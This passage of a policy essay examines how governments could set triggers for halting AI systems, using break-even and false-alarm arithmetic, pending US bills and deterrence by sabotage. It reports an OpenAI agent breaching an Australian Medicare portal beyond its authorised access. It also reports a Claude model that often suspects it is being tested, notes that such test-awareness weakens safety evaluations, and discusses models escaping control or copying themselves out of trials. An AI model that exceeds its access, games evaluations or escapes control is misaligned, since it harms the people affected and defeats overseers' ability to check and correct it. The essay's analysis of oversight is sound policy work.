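| 100 million | 50 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 10 million | 1 percent | 12.5 percent |

Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should support the halt in the first two cases and oppose it in the last, where the halt does almost nothing. At Ball's figure of 0.01 percent, the halt is not worthwhile in any of the three cases. Including the risk of tyranny would raise the break-even probabilities further. If the halt added a 1 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship, and people judged that a tenth as bad as extinction, the first would rise to 0.45 percent.

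### Counting both kinds of error

Opponents of precaution sometimes appeal to an "innovation principle", which says that lawmakers should fully assess how a new rule would affect innovation. European industry groups have promoted it since 2013. The economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, finds that the innovation principle is compatible with the weak precautionary principle. An official can count both the harm from wrongly allowing a dangerous system and the benefits lost by wrongly stopping a safe one. The conflict comes from the strong versions of the two principles, whose supporters believe that no other gain can outweigh safety or, on the other side, innovation.

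Kaivanto's model compares the expected costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *A* the extra cost of stopping it if it is safe, and *M* the extra cost of allowing it if it is dangerous. The ratio is

*R* = (1 − *p*)*A* / (*pM*).

Let *R* be the expected harm from stopping a safe system divided by the expected harm from allowing a dangerous one. If tests reveal nothing about a system's safety, officials should stop it when *R* is below 1 and allow it when *R* is above 1. Suppose allowing a dangerous system does 100 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, *R* is 0.09 and officials should stop the system, but at Ball's 0.01 percent, *R* is about 100 and they should allow it. If stopping the system creates risks of its own, *A*, the harm from stopping a safe system, rises and a halt becomes harder to justify.

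Better tests add a middle range of *R* in which officials should wait and monitor. If a dangerous system looks worse than a safe one on a test only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance, the two estimates still lead to opposite decisions. If the test gets this right 92 percent of the time, both estimates fall in the middle range, given the tolerance Kaivanto uses for illustration. Both officials should then wait for the result, although they will disagree about how bad it has to be before they stop the system. Kaivanto also predicts that people who distrust scientists will become polarised, because no test result can bring them closer together.

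The model applies only if officials can safely wait. Kaivanto recommends trials limited in time and scale, often called regulatory sandboxes, but thinks they suit particular uses of AI rather than the general-purpose models behind those uses. Officials can confine a trial of a medical chatbot to one hospital, but they might not be able to contain a superintelligence.

### Which disagreements are about facts

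Tegmark and Ball disagree first about facts. Researchers can study whether a control method works, how far AI speeds up medicine, and whether other countries would keep a promise to halt, though they may not get all the answers in time. The probability of extinction is especially hard to test, but it is still a factual question, and better evidence should bring the estimates closer together.

How much extinction matters is a question of value. Arbel and colleagues say it would be worse than billions of deaths because it would also end everything humanity might have gone on to do. The figures in the table count only people alive now. If someone also counts future generations and judges the loss a hundred times greater, the first break-even probability falls from 0.25 percent to 0.0025 percent, which is below Ball's estimate. A person could therefore accept all his facts about the danger and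 still support a halt. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that people have a moral duty to take the safer route even if a wonderful future is more likely than extinction.

People also disagree about when a government may restrict what others do. Two critics of AI regulation argued that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replied that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing laws. Some signatories of the Statement would object to superintelligence even if it were safe. Tegmark mentions religious leaders who think it would damage human dignity.

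The demand for a scientific consensus that AI is safe mixes a factual question with a value judgment. Scientists can estimate how likely a system is to escape control, but to call it safe they must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers might all agree that a reactor will melt down once in 10,000 years and still disagree about whether to build it.

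## What a defensible halt trigger for AI would look like

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its AI model Claude Fable 5, because officials feared the model's hacking abilities. The department used export controls, which Congress had created for other purposes. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, as Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock, a legal researcher, takes no position on whether the danger justified the order. He objects that officials had to improvise and that Anthropic got no due process.

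A halt trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a developer must stop training or operating an AI system. With a good trigger, Anthropic would have known what evidence could lead to a halt, who had to supply it and how the halt would end. Officials using a bad trigger might repeatedly halt safe systems, because most alarms from tests for rare dangers are false.

### Why most alarms would be false

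Suppose testers examine 100,000 AI systems, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. Their test catches 90 percent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe systems | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, so a system that sets off the alarm has a 1.8 percent chance of being dangerous, even though the test sounds accurate. Because 1.8 percent is above one percent, an official who followed Cheney's doctrine would treat the danger as certain after each alarm, and about 98 of every 100 halts would stop a system that isn't dangerous.

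Even if the test caught every dangerous system, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only to 2 percent. Cutting the rate of false alarms from 5 percent to 0.5 percent instead would raise it to 15 percent. But a better detection rate still matters, because one of the ten dangerous systems that the test missed might do more harm than thousands of needless halts.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common dangerous systems are. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, that chance is 0.18 percent, which is too low for the one percent doctrine to require action. If one in ten is dangerous, it is 67 percent. Two officials who trust the same test can therefore disagree about how to respond to an alarm if their estimates of that rate differ.

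A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of those of the first. A second alarm would raise the probability of danger from 1.8 percent to 24 percent, and a clear result would lower it to 0.19 percent. In practice, the two tests may make the same mistakes, and officials who wait for both to raise the alarm will miss 19 percent of dangerous systems instead of 10 percent. But if a short pause does little harm, it makes sense to pause the system and test it again before doing anything drastic.

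### An hour's pause and a worldwide shutdown

The break-even formula shows how cheap a pause has to be. A halt has a direct cost *C*, such as lost business, and it may also do harm *H*, for instance to patients in a hospital that relies on the system. With *L* again as the loss and *r* as the share of it that the halt prevents, the halt is worthwhile when

*p* > (*C* + *H*) / (*rL*).

Suppose the danger is a cyberattack that would do 1 billion dollars of damage. Pausing one system for an hour costs its developer 1 million dollars and does another 1 million in expected harm to users, and engineers who check the system in that hour have an even chance of preventing the attack. A pause breaks even if the probability of an attack is 2 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4 percent, so a single alarm is enough to justify one. There would be about 56 pauses for each real danger, which together would cost about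 110 million dollars and prevent an expected loss of 500 million.

Now suppose that shutting down AI worldwide for a month costs 500 billion dollars, causes another 100 billion dollars of harm and prevents 90 percent of the loss.

| Response | Loss if the danger is real | Break-even probability | Justified by one alarm (1.8 percent)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour pause of one system | 1 billion dollars | 0.4 percent | Yes |
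| Worldwide shutdown for a month | 1 billion dollars | None, since the shutdown costs more than the attack | No |
| Worldwide shutdown for a month | 10 trillion dollars | 6.7 percent | No |

A second alarm would raise the probability to 24 percent, enough to make the shutdown better than doing nothing against a 10-trillion-dollar danger. But officials could also suspend only the suspect system. If that cost 200 million dollars and prevented 80 percent of the loss, the worldwide shutdown would prevent another 10 percent. That would justify its enormous extra cost only if the probability exceeded 60 percent.

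The calculation changes if the harm is human extinction. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) quotes the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of the cost of extinction, 600 trillion dollars. At that cost, the shutdown breaks even when the chance of extinction is 0.11 percent, so a 1.8 percent chance would justify it. However, the one in 1,000 systems that the example counts as dangerous were those that might cause a costly cyberattack. If one system in a million could end humanity, an alarm would have only a 0.0018 percent chance of pointing to such a system, which is below the break-even point.

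False alarms would also recur. If developers tested 20 systems a month, they would get about one false alarm a month, and after each one the whole world would switch off its AI for another month. Someone who thinks that systems capable of ending humanity are far more common than one in a million may still favour a shutdown, but that person already has the arguments for a general halt without an alarm.

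### What the American proposals require

Anthropic and several members of Congress have proposed rules under which the government could stop a model. None was law as of 5 December 2026. The proposals differ in what must happen before officials may act and in who must prove it.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico obtained in October, sets the hardest test for the government to meet. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, as Bot Mutiny reports in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico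 Reports* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same harm thresholds, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order without going to court first. Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and has since revised it. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is only a discussion draft. It would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

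Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, would go furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a new Cabinet department to enforce the ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would also cover systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to *Reason*.

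| Proposal | Trigger | Burden of proof | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over 1 billion dollars in damage | On the government, in court | Not introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A "present or impending" risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars in property damage | On the Secretary of Commerce, if the developer asks for a hearing | Introduced in July, since revised |
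| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet government standards, or an emergency | On developers to meet the standards; the Secretary decides on emergency halts | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Any planned release of an advanced model | On the developer, who needs approval | Introduced in December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or a listed precursor trait | In effect on nobody, since the trait is enough | Introduced in September |

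Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER text set precise thresholds for harm but none for its probability. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a catastrophic risk under FRONTIER must be "foreseeable" and "material". The government could argue that a 1.8 percent chance of 50 deaths is material, and the developer could answer that 98 percent of such alarms are false. Unless Congress or a regulator decides in advance how probable the harm must be, a judge will have to decide during an emergency.

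The requirement of imminence protects developers from vague suspicions, much as Webster's test in the *Caroline* dispute was meant to protect other countries. It works less well if a model can do great damage without visible preparation. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The order against Fable 5 supports this claim, because the government stopped that model without proving anything to a judge. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates reacted angrily.

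The evaluators' independence also matters. Anthropic's draft would let the companies pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bullock criticises a similar arrangement in Illinois, where he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. An auditor who wants to be hired again has much more reason to avoid false alarms than to avoid misses.

A list of forbidden traits would let officials check whether a system had one without estimating how likely it was to kill anyone or arguing over whether the danger was imminent. It would also cause more false alarms. Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A narrower list would cause fewer false alarms, but it would miss any danger that the drafters had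 not thought of.

### The Medicare breach as a test case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

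If Anthropic's draft had been in force, a court probably could not have stopped the agent. A cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, but minor effects fall far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Officials would have had to show that the same agent was about to do something much worse. The July FRONTIER text sets almost the same threshold for an emergency order.

The MONITOR Act would have required approval of the model behind the agent first, which would have prevented the breach only if reviewers had found the fault. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says the SAFE AI Act's emergency power is for "serious and immediate danger", which the breach probably was not. The bill's liability rules fit the case better because they would make developers liable for unintended actions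 their models take against third parties. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have applied only if the agent had a listed trait, regardless of what it had done to the portal.

Most of these rules would not have led to a halt, which seems right for a breach with minor effects. But a harmless breach is still a warning. Suppose officials think an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and dangerous agents break into outside systems ten times as often as safe ones. After one breach, they should raise their estimate to about 1 percent. On the figures used above, that justifies pausing the agent for an hour to check it, and perhaps cutting its access to outside systems for longer, but not switching off other companies' models.

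Nobody in the Australian government could have ordered even a pause before September, because nobody there knew about the Medicare breach. Reporting rules therefore matter as much as the trigger. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* (Tom's Hardware) lists the incidents that a developer would have to report within 15 days. They include unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, a loss of control, and a model concealing a capability. Under that rule, American officials would have heard of the Medicare breach by early July if it counted as a loss of control, and they could have told Australia.

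These lower thresholds make sense for requiring a report, which is a small burden, but using them to trigger a shutdown would bring back the problem of false alarms. A duty to report can also discourage developers from looking for problems, since they cannot report what they have not found, so someone else needs the right to investigate.

### When a model suspects a test

The MONITOR Act, like any other licensing rule, requires the developer to supply evidence that a model is safe enough. The obvious evidence is good behaviour in tests, but this is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent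 of cases. This does not show that the model would have behaved worse elsewhere, but it makes good behaviour in the test less informative.

If the earlier test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems, a clear result lowers the probability of danger from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. But if dangerous systems often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20 percent of them, a clear result lowers the probability only to about one in 1,190 and gives the developer almost no evidence of safety.

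If regulators treat a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof of deception, no developer can show that its model is safe, just as Saddam Hussein could not show in 2003 that he had no weapons of mass destruction. Regulators could avoid this by deciding beforehand which results would count as evidence that a model is safe.

Lawmakers could also change what the developer has to prove. A company may be unable to show that a model will always behave well, but it can show that it limits what the model can reach, monitors it in ordinary use and can switch it off. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to have the technical means to stop a model's operations, cut off users' access and shut the model down completely, according to Rep. Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. An inspector can also find out in an afternoon whether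 anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure, a question Bureau of AI raises in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

Controls that hold against today's models may fail against a much more capable one, and a drill with a cooperative model shows little about one that resists. A regulator would need evidence about such systems from smaller models or a very restricted trial, gathered before the model had the chance to do harm.

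### Releasing a system in stages

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses an economic model to analyse restricted trials. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system at once or must try it on a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this policy gives the best outcome for society, even when developers are more optimistic than everyone else and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic they are.

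Economists would usually suggest taxing the harm instead. Suppose a system might do 1 billion dollars of damage and the developer would have to pay for it. A regulator who puts the chance at 5 percent calculates an expected loss of 50 million dollars. A developer who puts it at 0.1 percent expects to pay 1 million and releases the system anyway. The regulator could correct for this with a higher tax, but would have to know what the developer believes to set it. Liability of the kind in the SAFE AI Act has the same weakness, because an optimistic developer does not expect to pay.

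Guerreiro and colleagues also model how much a trial teaches. If *μ* people take part and *κ* is the number needed to be sure of learning something, the chance of getting useful information is

π(*μ*) = (*μ* / *κ*)<sup>α</sup>,

where α is below 1. With *κ* at one million users and α at 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of producing information and a trial with 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. In the model, harm to other people grows in proportion to the number of users. The larger trial is therefore five times as likely to be informative but exposes society to 25 times the harm.

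Companies already run something like the trial that Guerreiro and colleagues describe. They give the example of Anthropic, which gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They also point to more than 50 financial regulators that let firms try new products on a few customers first.

The assumption that harm grows with the number of users fits fraud or political polarisation well, but not a system that could copy itself out of the trial, because a single user or company employee might be enough to let it escape. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. Staged release is therefore a good way to avoid both a needless ban and a reckless launch when a mistake would be limited and reversible, but it protects poorly against the dangers that most worry Tegmark. Those dangers call for checks during training, which the SAFE AI Act would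 allow. Under the Act, a government centre could limit how fast a company's models gain capability.

### Reasons that others can check

A trigger needs numbers, but officials can start with reasonable numbers and reach very different answers. Phillips-Robins considered this problem in 2022 for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and proposed changes to Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on how agencies should weigh the benefits and costs of new rules. He rejected the precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, partly because it doesn't help officials choose between precautions. No policy rules out the worst possible pandemic, so an official who wants to prevent it still has to decide which policies to pay for.

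Phillips-Robins would have agencies estimate benefits and costs in numbers, then also defend the decision in ordinary language. His main reason is that some dangers have fat tails, meaning that extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve like that of human height. For example, the largest pandemics kill more people than all the others combined.

Fat tails make a threshold such as 1 billion dollars misleading. Suppose a real alarm has a 90 percent chance of leading to a 1-billion-dollar loss, a 9 percent chance of 10 billion and a 1 percent chance of 1 trillion. The expected loss is 11.8 billion dollars, and the 1 percent case accounts for 10 billion of it. An official who considered only the most likely outcome would use a loss of 1 billion in the break-even formula and set the trigger almost twelve times too high. But the 1 percent estimate also has the least evidence behind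 it, so someone who wanted a halt could get one by raising it slightly.

Phillips-Robins distrusts any case that depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. The larger the claimed effect, he argues, the more weight officials should give to their general experience of such claims. A regulation might plausibly save ten lives, but a claim that it will save billions may mean that the analyst has made a mistake. He accepts that some low-probability bets are worth taking, but wants officials to have an argument that does not rest only on multiplying the probability by the size of the loss. This test would catch many invented disasters, but it could also lead officials to dismiss a real danger because nothing like it had happened before. For that reason, he also tells agencies not to ignore a risk merely because it falls below some threshold.

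He goes further than he needs to when he calls deep uncertainty incoherent, a claim he bases on an argument by Milton Friedman that Sunstein rejected. A halt trigger can partly avoid this dispute. If a pause breaks even at a probability of 0.4 percent and a worldwide shutdown at 6.7 percent, an official does not have to say whether the probability is 1 percent or 3 percent, because either would justify the pause but not the shutdown. The written reasons should state the break-even figure so that a judge or a rival expert can see how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision.

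### How a halt ends

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules for halt orders. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, on a preliminary judgement. A final order would need a written finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state how the developer could get it lifted, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer had met those conditions or the risk had passed.

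A developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal limits on restricting AI, concludes that requiring approval may raise issues of procedural due process, which includes the right to a fair hearing. The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an improvised order like the one in June would no longer be lawful on that ground.

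These rules address several complaints about worst-case reasoning. The Secretary cannot rely on a film plot, because the finding must be in writing and others can examine it. Requiring a fresh finding for each renewal is a stronger check than the expiry dates in the Patriot Act, which Congress could extend without looking at new evidence. But the same Secretary makes the finding each time, and developers replace their models every few months, so two or three renewals could amount to a permanent ban on a model nobody had proved dangerous.

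The parts that seem to work best could be combined into one graduated trigger. The 45-day and 90-day periods come from the FRONTIER Act.

| Response | Evidence needed | Who must supply it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one system for an hour | One alarm from a test with known error rates | The tester | Automatically, unless a second test also raises the alarm |
| Suspend it for up to 45 days | A second, independent alarm or a serious incident | The regulator, in writing | On expiry, or when the developer fixes the fault |
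| Suspend it for up to 90 days | A written comparison of the loss prevented with the cost and harm of the halt | The regulator, before a judge if the developer objects | On expiry, unless the regulator has new evidence |
| Refuse a wider release | No successful limited trial | The developer | When the controls hold in a trial that both sides agreed on beforehand |

Larger steps require more evidence. A tester needs very little to stop one system for an hour, but a government needs much more to stop it for three months. For a new and more capable system, the burden of proof falls on the developer, because the developer has the evidence and nobody yet depends on the product.

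The weak point is speed. If a system could do irreversible harm within minutes of the first alarm, an hour's pause would come too late, and so would the hearings. A government that took this possibility seriously would have to act earlier, by limiting training, on much thinner evidence. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have tried to allow for both. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

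### Sabotaging a rival's project

All these rules apply to companies a government can regulate. A government cannot order another country's laboratory to halt, but it could try to sabotage the work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states already have this option and should use it as a deterrent. If one country tried to build AI powerful enough to let it dominate the others, its rivals could disrupt the project with cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

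Sabotaging a rival's AI project is the closest parallel in AI policy to preventive war. The rival has not attacked anyone and may not be about to, and the attacker acts because waiting seems more dangerous. The strategy's best defence is that the threat, if credible, might never have to be carried out, since a government that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Nuclear deterrence worked that way, but a nuclear power would retaliate after an attack everyone could see. A government using sabotage would have to strike on its own estimate of how close a rival was to a breakthrough.

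Critics doubt that governments could make that estimate. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that intelligence agencies might miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for it. Agencies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm leaves few traces. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reached a similar conclusion in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). If one foreign project in 1,000 was dangerous and spies were as accurate as the test in the earlier example, 98 percent of the attacks would hit harmless projects. Real intelligence is likely to be less accurate than that test, as it was in Iraq.

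A false alarm would also do far more harm than an hour of lost business. Suppose an attack on a rival's data centre has a 2 percent chance of starting a war that kills 10 million people, an expected loss of 200,000 lives. If the rival's project has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and the delay caused by the attack cuts that risk by a tenth, the attack saves an expected 8 million lives. On these figures the attack is easily worthwhile, and a supporter could say that the stakes leave no other choice.

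But the calculation assumes that sabotage makes the rival's project safer. The rival might instead rebuild in secret, with less testing, and speed up because it expected another attack. If that added a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction, it would cancel the benefit and leave only the 200,000 expected deaths from war. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Unlike a 45-day suspension, an attack cannot expire if the evidence turns out to be wrong. To pass the UN panel's test of last resort, a government would first have to offer its rival inspections that both sides could trust.
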